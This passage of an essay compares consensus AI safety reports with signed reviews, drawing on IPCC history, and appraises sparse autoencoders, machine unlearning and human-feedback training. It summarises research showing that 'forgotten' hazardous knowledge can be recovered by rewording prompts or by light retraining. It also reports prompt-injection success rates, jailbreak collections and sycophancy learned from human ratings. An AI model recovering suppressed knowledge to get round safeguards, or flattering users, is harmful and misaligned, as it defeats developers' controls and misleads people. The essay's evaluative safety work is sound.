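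Next, someone adds "may" and "remains uncertain". Such hedges are often correct. They weaken the text only if the members are individually more confident than the sentence they signed implies, and a reader can't tell whether they are. Finally, the committee could decide to cover only methods that companies already use. That would be a respectable reason to leave out echo auditing, but the report would then also omit the members' opinions of it.

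A report can describe a disagreement without showing how many experts hold each view. Bengio wrote in the executive summary of the interim report that some experts expected AI progress to slow down while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. That sentence would be true whether the experts were evenly divided or divided 70 to 5.

To see the loss in numbers, suppose each of the five members privately estimates the probability that echo auditing will fail, meaning it will catch fewer than half of planted lies in the strongest models of 2028. Their estimates are 35%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 95%.

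A member can accept the statement "the probability of failure is at least X%" only if her own estimate is X% or higher. The strongest statement the committee can make therefore depends on how many members have to accept it.

| What the committee publishes | What the reader learns |
|---|---|
| A statement that all five accept | At least 35% |
| A statement that four of the five accept | At least 60% |
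| The median estimate | 80% |
| The full spread | 35%, 60%, 80%, 90%, 95% |

In practice, the unanimous statement would probably have no number in it and would read "the method may fail".

The difference can change a decision. Suppose a government can develop a backup method for $1 million, and the backup will save $2 million if echo auditing fails. It is worth developing if the probability of failure is above 50%. At the median estimate of 80%, the expected saving is $1.6 million, so the government should develop it. An official who takes the unanimous figure as the committee's best estimate will calculate an expected saving of $700,000 and reject the backup, although four of the five experts would have developed it.

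Unanimity also gives one member a lot of power. If the most optimistic member lowers her estimate from 35% to 10%, the unanimous figure falls to 10% while the median stays at 80%. Unanimity weakens good news too, since the strongest statement about success that all five would accept is that its probability is at least 5%. The rule therefore makes a committee less informative about both failure and success, and it softens a negative verdict only when most members hold one.

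The median has a weakness too, because it can hide disagreement. The committee's median would be the same if the estimates were 78%, 79%, 80%, 81% and 82%, so a reader would not learn that one member thought the method would probably work. She might be the only one who has seen the latest experiment. The full spread is the most informative option, especially if each member adds a sentence of reasons, but it is harder to quote in a ministerial briefing.

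A voting rule is a compromise. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested letting an advisory council amend the UN panel's reports by a two-thirds majority, partly to encourage political support. It also mentioned notes of dissent. In a committee of five, a two-thirds majority takes four votes, which would raise the strongest statement the committee could make about echo auditing from 35% to 60%. But the rule would also let a political majority weaken a sentence the scientists had got right.

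### What happened at the IPCC

Climate science has the longest record for testing this, because the IPCC has published assessments since 1990. The debate about how cautious those assessments are has mostly been about ice.

In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by roughly 18 to 60 centimetres by the end of the century. The range came from models that could not represent some of the ways an ice sheet can break up quickly. A critique reproduced by Grist gives the example of Antarctica's Larsen B ice shelf. In early 2002, a large section of it disintegrated in about five weeks, and the glaciers behind it began to flow faster into the ocean. The models captured neither the collapse nor the effect of losing the shelf that had held the glaciers back.

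Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues made that critique in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). They thought the IPCC had left out the possible contribution from West Antarctica because its authors couldn't agree on one. They pointed out that the authors could have used other methods, such as asking specialists for their estimates. More generally, they argued that emphasizing consensus draws attention to the expected outcome, that policymakers then anchor on the numbers, and that a consensus may exclude or play down more extreme possibilities.

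*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a reply in the same journal, called several of these statements misleading and disputed that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The reply has a point, because the IPCC's summary labelled the range as excluding rapid changes in ice flow and warned that larger values could not be ruled out. But these caveats were easy to miss. A climate scientist interviewed by IEEE Spectrum complained that the IPCC did not state the range and the limits of the models together, so reporters and officials took the range as the full story.

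None of this proves blunting, because it doesn't show what the experts privately believed. Interviews come closer to showing that. According to an abstract posted by Curry (2012) in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer interviewed people involved in the assessments to learn why a consensus about West Antarctica in the IPCC's third assessment had broken down before the fourth. They attributed the change partly to new evidence and partly to how the IPCC chose its authors and how the writing groups worked. If choosing different authors could have changed the text, then the text reflected more than the evidence.

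Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, looked for a pattern across several cases, including Arctic ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They found that scientists had more often been too conservative than alarmist, contrary to a common criticism of climate science. In particular, they found that the IPCC's assessments of the physical science had underestimated at least some important aspects of warming. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama".

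They suggested that scientists hold back because their profession values restraint, scepticism and moderation, which matters when applying the finding to AI. If they are right, a climate scientist who writes alone will hold back too, and the committee may add little to that restraint. Voting rules and notes of dissent won't help much with a habit that members bring with them. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers, since Oppenheimer is an author of all three studies and Oreskes of two.

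Mistakes in the other direction also happen. The IPCC's 2007 assessment claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which the IPCC later withdrew because it had no good evidence for the date. The claim was in a chapter on Asia that had been through expert and government review.

Government approval is a separate source of pressure, and its effects are much easier to see. Scientists write the chapters of an IPCC report, but government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on cutting emissions. They removed figures showing emissions by country income group because some governments feared the groupings would affect negotiations over how much each country should cut. They also cut much of the material on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead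 the chapter on that subject, suggested that the document was really a summary by policymakers.

The delegates simply omitted the data from the summary. Nobody claimed that the data were wrong. The underlying chapters kept them, so readers of the full technical report lost nothing, but most ministers read only the summary. Outsiders could see exactly what the delegates had removed by comparing the final draft with the approved text.

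### Words that readers hear differently

The IPCC tries to limit vagueness with calibrated language, fixed phrases tied to stated ranges of probability. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "unlikely" no more than 33%. This should help a committee, because its members have to argue about a probability rather than about wording. In the example of the five experts, three could accept that echo auditing is "likely" to fail, and one more could accept "more likely than not", which the IPCC uses for anything above 50%.

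Readers don't necessarily interpret phrases like "very likely" as the writers meant them. In a 2009 experiment, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked people to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities intended. For both likely and unlikely events, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC meant. They took "very likely", for example, to mean less than 90%. The estimates also varied a good deal between people, partly according to what they already believed about climate change. Budescu and other colleagues later found the same pattern in samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages.

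So a verdict can lose strength when the committee agrees on a phrase and again when somebody reads it. The second loss is easier to reduce. In both studies, readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the phrase. A table of definitions elsewhere in the report helped less, probably because few people keep turning back to it.

In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues write that general-purpose AI "will likely automate" a wide range of cognitive tasks, but they don't give a probability range for "likely" there. They also call it plausible that progress by 2030 slows down, continues at current rates or accelerates dramatically. An official could read "plausible" as 5% or as 50%, and would prepare very differently in each case.

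The 2026 edition does some of what Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted from the IPCC. Its writers worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI capabilities, and included four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that range from stagnation to faster progress. Scenarios are a good way to keep extreme possibilities in a joint text, because a member can agree that a scenario is worth describing without agreeing that it is probable.

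### What agreement is good for

Consensus drafting has advantages, and some of them come from the same procedures that weaken a text. If the expert who put the chance of failure at 95% had misread a graph, for example, four colleagues would probably have noticed before the report came out. A strong claim that survives hostile reading by people with opposite expectations deserves more trust than one that only sympathetic readers have checked. The glacier error shows that review misses some mistakes, but a report without review would almost certainly contain more mistakes of that kind.

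Agreement also gives an assessment authority. Even Oppenheimer and colleagues wrote that the IPCC's conclusion, in its first assessment, about how fast the world would probably warm had helped to start negotiations on the UN's climate convention. A bolder statement from six scientists might have been more accurate but achieved nothing.

Their case against consensus also depended on timing, since they argued that agreement was no longer as critical to governments once climate science had established its general credibility. Research on AI risk has not reached that point. Governments still disagree about whether some of the risks are real, so a modest statement with wide support may be worth more to them than it was to climate negotiators in 2007. But AI changes much faster than the climate, and a text delayed to reach agreement may describe systems nobody uses any more.

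Some scientists defend restraint for a related reason. *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy* (Oreskes and Lewandowsky, 2015) describes a dispute between the climate scientist James Hansen, who warned against scientists' reluctance to speak publicly about the threat, and others who feared "crying wolf" and thought that reticence protects credibility. Oreskes and Lewandowsky objected that reticence is more than a matter of style. This seems right, because a calm tone leaves the content of an assessment intact, but deliberately lowering a probability makes it less accurate.

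### How much of this applies to AI reports

The UK government said in 2024 that practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired the principles for the AI report. The IPCC and the AI report both summarise published research, use large international teams, seek comments from governments and outside experts, and avoid recommending policies. But governments do not approve the AI report line by line, as they do at the IPCC, so what happened in Berlin could not happen to it in the same way.

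| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles the summary's wording | Governments, with the authors present | The Chair | The panel |
| Do governments approve the summary line by line? | Yes | No | No |
| Do outside experts review drafts? | Yes | Yes | No formal process yet |
| Time to produce a report | Six to seven years | About a year | Less than five months |

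The other possible causes of blunting remain. Reviewers can still object to a sentence, writers can leave out what they can't settle, and AI researchers may favour restraint as much as climate scientists do. The Chair's final say should protect strong statements from a single objector, but it also makes the text depend more on one person's judgement. If Bengio is too worried about a risk, or not worried enough, no plenary can correct him. The IPCC's record gives officials reason to ask what an AI report might have left out, but not to assume that every risk in it is understated by the same amount.

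The 2025 Singapore Consensus, whose 2026 successor covers the same subject, came from a different process. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They sorted the work into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Agreeing on priorities is easier than agreeing on how well research is going, because people who think echo auditing is promising and people who think it is failing can both vote for more research on it. A list of priorities can also expand to include every participant's subject. A funder can learn from it which problems many experts consider worth studying, but very little about whether the current attempts are working.

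The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is closer to the IPCC in purpose, but its members write the text themselves. The secretary-general chose 40 candidates from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them. According to the panel's *FAQ*, the UN does not review or approve the findings. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that developing countries had wanted governments to give the panel some guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

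The members divided into seven working groups, which could read each other's drafts and attend each other's meetings. Volunteers from each group formed a smaller team that made urgent editorial decisions. Bengio described these arrangements to the General Assembly in June 2026, at the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). He said the panel might set up a way to consult outside experts, which suggests it had none for its preliminary report. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, later said the members had written the report in about a month and a half, which left little time for such consultation.

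At the June meeting, Ressa said that "consensus has a cost" and that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center". She told the governments that they would receive "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". At a July press briefing recorded by the United Nations, she called the contents the minimum that all the members agreed on.

That is the 35% in the example of the five experts. The United Nations panel describes a looser standard in its report's disclaimer, where it claims a broad consensus but does not expect any member to endorse every point. (The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably meaning "unanimous".) Any sentence that a member rejected is stronger than the minimum, and readers can't tell which sentences those are.

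Ressa's remarks are still the best direct evidence of blunting in an AI assessment, because she was present. Both co-chairs also made their own statements on the day the report came out, and comparing these with the report provides a small check. In the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Ressa said that the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high. The executive summary is milder, warning that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing risk may lead to catastrophic outcomes. But "too high" is a judgement about which risks are acceptable, and the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. Bengio had argued at the briefing that recommendations would politicise the panel's work. His own statement, that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm, is fairly close to the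 report.

The two co-chairs who spoke to the press are also a poor sample of the 40 members, some of whom may have found the joint text too strong. The text is bold in places. It has a heading that describes AI capabilities as "advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them", and the report's listed authors include two Americans, two Chinese scientists and a Russian.

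## What the different reviews say about the same techniques

The co-chairs' remarks are testimony about the UN panel's drafting. Another way to look for blunting is to compare the wording of a joint text with what named people have written about the same methods. The 2026 International AI Safety Report suits this well because its section on technical safeguards includes a table with a short entry on each of 17 methods. Bengio and colleagues introduce the table as a summary of the methods' effectiveness and open problems, so a reader can reasonably expect it to contain some judgments.

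### Seventeen entries with one shape

In each entry, Bengio and colleagues explain a method, then name a strength and one or two limitations. For example, they call content filters, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, "a very effective way to reduce accidental harms and misuse risks", then add that filters need extra computing power and are vulnerable to some attacks.

All 17 entries give a strength and then at least one limitation, introduced by "however" in 13 entries and "but" in four. None states which side matters more, so all 17 count as two-sided. A stricter count might exclude two entries, leaving 15. The entry on filters calls them "very effective", which suggests that their strength outweighs their weaknesses. The entry on interpretability and verification tools suggests the opposite by calling them "rarely competitive performance-wise in practice".

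Each of these methods probably does have a strength and a limitation, so a two-sided entry is reasonable, but the limitations differ enormously in seriousness. Sandboxing prevents an AI agent from acting directly on the outside world, and its listed drawback, that the agent can't then do certain tasks, is close to a definition of sandboxing. For monitors that check a model's internal computation for deception, the listed drawback is that "current methods lack robustness and reliability", which is close to saying that they don't work yet. Both drawbacks come after a "however", and an official who skims the table could easily give them equal weight.

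### Is there a hidden scale?

The writers might have graded the methods through their choice of words. Sorting the entries by how they describe the strength gives this:

| Wording of the strength | Number | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| "very effective" | 1 | Content filters |
| "essential" in some applications | 1 | Human oversight of decisions |
| "effective" | 4 | Training from human feedback; adversarial training; monitoring a model's written reasoning; sandboxing |
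| "can be" useful or efficient, or "can help" | 3 | Removing harmful training data; monitoring internal computation; monitoring users |
| "offer" or "enable" something | 3 | Unlearning; interpretability and verification; monitoring hardware |
| "help", "facilitate" | 5 | Balancing differing viewpoints; identifying models; tracing which model another came from; watermarks; detecting AI-generated content |

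Gavin Leech, who introduced the first Shallow Review, gives the top of the list some outside support in *AI in 2025*, his separate editorial for the 2025 edition. He judged that models' own resistance to attack was not improving much, and that the practical gains came from auxiliary models placed around them. This fits the table's ratings of "very effective" for filters and only "effective" for adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and train it to resist.

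The rest of the scale does not match the text around it. Bengio and colleagues rate removing harmful training data only as "can be useful" in the table, but a page later they call it an effective mitigation against some undesired capabilities. In their section on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, they write that it can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Few of the 17 methods get such a strong comparison anywhere. Adversarial training has a higher rating in the table, but in the text they describe a cat-and-mouse game in which attackers consistently find new ways through.

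The words also describe success at different jobs. Sandboxing is "effective" at limiting the harm an agent can do, while monitoring written reasoning is "effective" at spotting flaws in how a model reasons. Even if the writers chose every word carefully, calling both methods "effective" would not mean they are equally good. Readers should probably take "very effective" as real praise and ignore differences among the lower ratings.

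### Blunt about the whole, silent about the order

The joint text is still frank about the weaknesses of current techniques, and a harsher committee would probably have had little to add. Bengio and colleagues state that developers still can't fully prevent AI systems from performing "well-known and overtly harmful actions", such as giving instructions for crimes. They cite an initiative that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. They also see fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard open-weight models.

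They support this with developers' own figures for prompt injection, where an attacker inserts instructions into material that a model reads. The figures give how often an attacker succeeded within ten attempts against major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The success rate has fallen but is still relatively high. Allowing ten attempts is sensible because real attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

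The section doesn't rank safeguards by merit. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that safeguards differ in how common, effective and well proven they are, but their example mostly concerns how common they are. Adversarial training is used in almost all of the most advanced models, while interpretability and formal verification have seen little use in products. An official learns which safeguards companies have chosen, and may wrongly assume that these are the best ones.

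A large group can more easily sign a statement that all safeguards are imperfect than a ranking, which would put some members' methods at the bottom. Another possible explanation is that nobody knows how the methods rank. They do different jobs, and Bengio and colleagues complain of limited evidence on how well any of them works in real use. Leech had no committee to satisfy, yet he wrote that he couldn't give the number he most wanted to, the net change in safety over the year.

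A fairer test is to take individual methods and see whether people writing under their own names had firmer things to say.

### Interpretability

Bengio and colleagues put interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in the same entry as mathematical verification. They list one strength, that these tools let evaluators give higher-confidence assurances of safety, and two limitations, that current methods rely on assumptions and rarely match the performance of alternatives. In the accompanying text, they mention a proof of concept in which interpretability tools helped evaluators find harmful behaviour, and report "significant debate among experts" about the promise of both approaches.

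Much of that debate had been about the sparse autoencoder. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, most of which are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the list from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry would stand for one concept a person could recognise.

In March 2025, eleven months before the International AI Safety Report came out, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether the dictionary was useful. They compared it with a linear probe at detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each number in the list by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results.

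Smith and colleagues used the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 model. They had 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 similar ones for checking. Another 3,850 came from different collections and included jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to break its rules) that were absent from the training data. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. They expected the sparse autoencoder to do well on these unfamiliar prompts, since a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

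The researchers measured the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and at least 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A classifier using a single entry from the autoencoder's dictionary couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 entries fit them and handled similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had expected it to have an advantage. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

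Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the autoencoder's rebuilt list instead of the original. On unfamiliar prompts, its score was 0.048 lower, which means it ranked about one pair of prompts in 20 the wrong way round, compared with at most one in 1,000 for the probe trained on the original list. The autoencoder had apparently lost information that the probe needed.

The team then made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and turned to other projects, such as studying models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive. It also speculated that the field had over-invested in sparse autoencoders. The team reached this verdict even though it had spent a lot of effort on the method and had every reason to judge it favorably.

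They also gave reasons not to read too much into the result. It would not have changed their plans on its own, but several other groups had found similar things at about the same time. The autoencoder had helped them notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. Correcting this also helped the linear probe, which tilted the comparison slightly in the probe's favour. In hindsight, they weren't sure that even a perfect autoencoder ought to win this particular test.

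*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Simpler methods did about as well as sparse autoencoders, even on tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising, such as finding faults in a dataset. Two of the paper's five authors also signed the Google DeepMind post, so the two conclusions aren't fully independent.

The replies mostly defended the future of sparse autoencoders. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga argues that people who now say they don't work are overcorrecting. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an informal companion to the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, accepts that it is reasonable to pursue a more ambitious version, as long as nobody takes this to mean that the current ones are great. Later evidence on the current ones was unfavorable. *Sanity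 Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, tested them on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, despite accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input fairly well even when most of the features it has learned are wrong.

### The return to neurons

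By late 2026, some researchers were questioning why the field had needed the dictionary. The field had moved away from studying neurons, a network's basic computing units, because many seemed to do several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

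*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons do as well as sparse autoencoders at describing a model's computation with few parts. In October, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went much further, arguing that the field had misread its classic examples, one of which he had helped to discover. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, he estimated that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. An automated project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable.

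Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, so he has a commercial reason to be optimistic. He also has to explain why he changed his mind. He acknowledges that his number is imprecise, since it depends on how much weak activity one counts and on what qualifies as one job, and he doesn't think a single score is very important. He had removed the number from a draft but put it back because early readers felt lost without one.

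Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, came to a compatible view at Anthropic by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron activates for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but it adds the word "John" to the output in both cases. Their 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so it makes no sense to add or subtract them.

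*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026), had described neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter much on any piece of text. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a prompt reply to the new optimism, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that the figures came from one model. Keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the relevant parts of that model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Whether larger models are getting easier to read depends on which measure is used, and the number is presumably what matters to someone who has to inspect the neurons.

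Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that hand-picked neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

So "rarely competitive" was a fair summary in February 2026, and for detection it still seems roughly right. The joint text cut detail here more than it softened the judgment. It doesn't mention that the most popular tool had performed worse than one of the simplest, or that a leading team had changed its plans as a result. The table also separates the two tools, because the simpler one, a linear probe used to detect harmful behaviour, would come under monitoring of internal computation, several rows below interpretability.

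At least one signed opinion was warmer than the corresponding passage in the International AI Safety Report, though its praise was faint. In December 2025, Leech wrote that, for the first time, public interpretability tools "sometimes work somewhat". His examples included a detector that uses linear probes to catch a model's false statements as the model writes, and a large company that uses sparse autoencoders to identify personal information.

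### Machine unlearning

In machine unlearning, developers train a model further so that it loses particular knowledge, such as how to carry out a cyberattack. In their table, Bengio and colleagues describe this as training to "actively suppress harmful capabilities". They then credit it as "a targeted way of removing harmful capabilities", but add that current algorithms "can be non-robust" and can affect other abilities.

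The entry describes the method as both suppressing and removing knowledge without distinguishing the two, and which word is accurate turned out to be the main question about the method. Suppressed knowledge is still in the model, and somebody may be able to recover it with a clever prompt or a little retraining. This matters especially for open-weight models, whose developers can't monitor how people use them.

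Two pieces of research in November 2026 supported the word "suppress". Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten, but reworded questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). The typical rate was presumably lower.

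Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. A Chinese news report on the work, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes their test, which used 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. When asked for the letter of the right answer, which is the usual method, some models scored close to 25%, no better than guessing among four options, and seemed to have forgotten everything. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the answers instead. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

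They also found how some of the hiding works. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts the model's calculations. In others, the model seems to compute the answer and then block it just before the output. For two methods, removing a single shift in the model's internal signals raised the share of questions where the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. 新智元 adds that the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test were of the trigger type. An official who compared unlearning methods by their test scores might therefore have picked the ones whose effects are easiest to reverse.

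Most of this can't fairly be held against a report that used evidence from before December 2025, but a similar result was already more than a year old by then. In October 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then asked about other facts that couldn't be deduced from the first set. According to 新智元, accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. "Can be non-robust" describes a method with that result no better than it would describe one that failed one time in fifty. In the longer text, Bengio and colleagues say a little more firmly that robust unlearning has been challenging so far, though they also write that these methods can make models substantially safer.

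This is the clearest loss of specificity among the three techniques. But a flat statement that unlearning doesn't work would have gone beyond the evidence, because in 9 of Anthropic's 23 models the right answer no longer came first on most of the questions.

### Training from human feedback

The third technique is the standard way to turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant. People rate the model's answers, and developers train it to produce answers that people rate highly. Bengio and colleagues call this an effective way for models to learn beneficial behaviour, but warn that training them too hard for approval can make them deceptive or sycophantic.

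In the text below the table, they go further and call positive feedback "a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour", limited by human error and bias. In their example of sycophancy, a user asks for an opinion of a haiku whose last line has six syllables instead of five, and the model calls it lovely without mentioning the extra syllable. A person rating the exchange might well prefer that answer to a correction, and training would then reward it.

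None of the signed reviews discussed here grades this technique separately. The closest is Leech's verdict on the whole approach it belongs to. He calls the world's actual strategy "iterative alignment", meaning adjusting what models produce with a stack of techniques that "everyone admits are individually weak". He adds that companies won't tell outsiders what is in the stack, so outsiders can't check whether its parts would all fail together.

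This matters for the usual argument that several weak safeguards add up to a strong one. Suppose a company has three safeguards and each misses 20% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.8% of attacks get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all miss the same attacks, 20% get through, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. Bengio and colleagues reasonably present layered safeguards as a response to the weakness of individual ones, but the benefit depends on how much their failures overlap, which Leech says nobody outside the companies can examine.

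The descriptions of human feedback as "effective" and "weak" probably concern different questions, though they look contradictory. The method works well for making a model polite and useful in ordinary conversation, as anyone who has used a model without it can confirm. It is much less reliable when someone tries to break the model. Leech points to research in which a small amount of further training on harmless-looking material brought out a villainous character. He considered this good news on the whole, because it suggests that bad traits are linked in a model and that developers can reduce them together.

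He judged that the newest models of late 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, were much less sycophantic than earlier ones. The table lists sycophancy as a main drawback of the method but doesn't indicate whether it was getting better or worse. His editorial is labeled as subjective impressions, so his judgment isn't a measurement.

### What contributors write elsewhere

Comparisons like these can't separate the effect of joint drafting from a difference of opinion. The Google DeepMind team may have thought less of sparse autoencoders than the report's writers did. A more useful comparison is between the joint text and what its own contributors have published elsewhere.

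Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is a member of the writing group. In 2023 he posted his own series of essays about interpretability for engineers. He criticized the large gap between the research and its practical applications, and argued that researchers should produce tools that help with real problems. The joint table applies much the same standard when it describes the tools as rarely competitive in practice. The contributor list doesn't show whether Casper worked on that entry, but if he did, the group kept most of his criticism in a shorter form.

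Dan Hendrycks, one of the informal reviewers, published an article with Laura Hiscott in 2025 against piece-by-piece interpretability, with "misguided" in the title. The joint section contains nothing so strong, and his view presumably became one side of the "significant debate". But a reviewer doesn't control the text, and other experts disagreed with him, so adopting his verdict would have misreported the range of opinion.

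Two people are far too few to measure an effect. Both also wrote their own pieces before the report, for readers who follow the field and enjoy debate, while the report is for officials who may not know what a sparse autoencoder is. So some of the difference in tone would remain even if Casper had written the report alone.

The two-sided format also appears in reports written without a committee of 100. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a signed report from August 2026, gives the evidence and then the limitations for each of five kinds of safeguard. People who write for policymakers may choose this layout because it is orderly and looks fair, regardless of who has to approve the text.

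A paper with many authors can still rank problems by seriousness. In 2023, Casper and Xander Davies led a paper with about 30 co-authors on the problems of training from human feedback. They separated the problems that better versions of the method could fix from those so fundamental that developers would need something else, so readers can tell which to worry about most. The corresponding entry in the International AI Safety Report had room for only one sentence on limitations, but adding the word "fixable" or "fundamental" would have been enough to make the same distinction.

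## Choosing a format and checking verdicts afterwards

How much judgment a review should contain depends on who will use it. An entry that gives both sides is enough for an official who only needs to know that machine unlearning exists and has limits, but a donor deciding whether to fund more of it also needs the reviewer's judgment.

### Matching the review to the reader

| Reader | Decision | Most useful format | What it costs |
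|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | Where to give this year | Graded review with a funding recommendation | Hard work for the grader, and advice that dates within months |
| New researcher | What to work on, and whom to ask | Catalogue with a separate signed editorial | About 140 hours for the entries alone, and some errors |
| Grantmaker | Which areas to fund, then which applicants | Catalogue and expert survey, then its own private grading | Several months for the survey, with few raters per area |
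| Government | Which claims it can safely act on | Consensus assessment with signed dissents | About a year of work involving 100 experts, and weaker verdicts |

(The 140 hours is two hours for each of the roughly 70 agendas in the 2025 Shallow Review. Collecting and filtering the links took more time on top of that.)

Donors and grantmakers need different help from a review. Someone with $10,000 to give usually can't investigate groups herself, so she needs a reviewer to recommend one. A grantmaker has staff who can read private budgets and interview applicants, so it gains more from an overview of the field. Catalogues are less useful for this than they could be. The 2024 Shallow Review was meant to show funders what already had money and how much, but it says this proved hard.

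A new researcher may spend years on the agenda she picks, so she needs both a catalogue of agendas and the opinions of experienced people about which ones have stalled.

Governments need a text that officials can rely on when ministries disagree. Governments nominated advisers to the report by Bengio and colleagues, so an official can cite it to a sceptical counterpart whose own government took part. A blogger's review lacks that government involvement, however good her judgment is.

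A consensus assessment would serve officials better if all its contributors, not just government nominees, could publish short signed dissents. In the echo auditing example, the members at 95% and 35% could each add 100 words beside the agreed "may fail", giving their number and main reason. Officials would then see that there was a real dispute and know whom to call about it. A newspaper might quote the most alarming dissent as the view of the whole group, but printing the number of members who share each dissent would help prevent this.

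### A catalogue and a separate editorial

In 2025, the Shallow Review's team published its catalogue and Gavin Leech's opinions as two posts. The opinions post, *AI in 2025*, began as the catalogue's editorial and became long enough to stand alone. Because the two are separate, a researcher who thinks Leech is wrong about everything can still use the catalogue, and the people who helped check the catalogue haven't endorsed his opinions. Readers can also report factual errors in the catalogue, such as a wrong paper title, separately from disputing Leech's judgments.

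The catalogue doesn't fully separate description from judgement. Its compilers complain that Chinese companies often don't attempt to be safe. They also express excitement about work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

A bigger problem is that Leech mostly assesses AI systems and the world's overall strategy for making them safe, and doesn't go through the catalogue agenda by agenda. A student choosing between two agendas will often find a neutral description of each and no opinion on either. The compilers could ask a named specialist for two sentences of opinion on each agenda and link to them from the entry. At half an hour each, 70 opinions would take 35 hours, though finding 70 people willing to sign them would probably be harder than writing them.

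### Letter grades for companies

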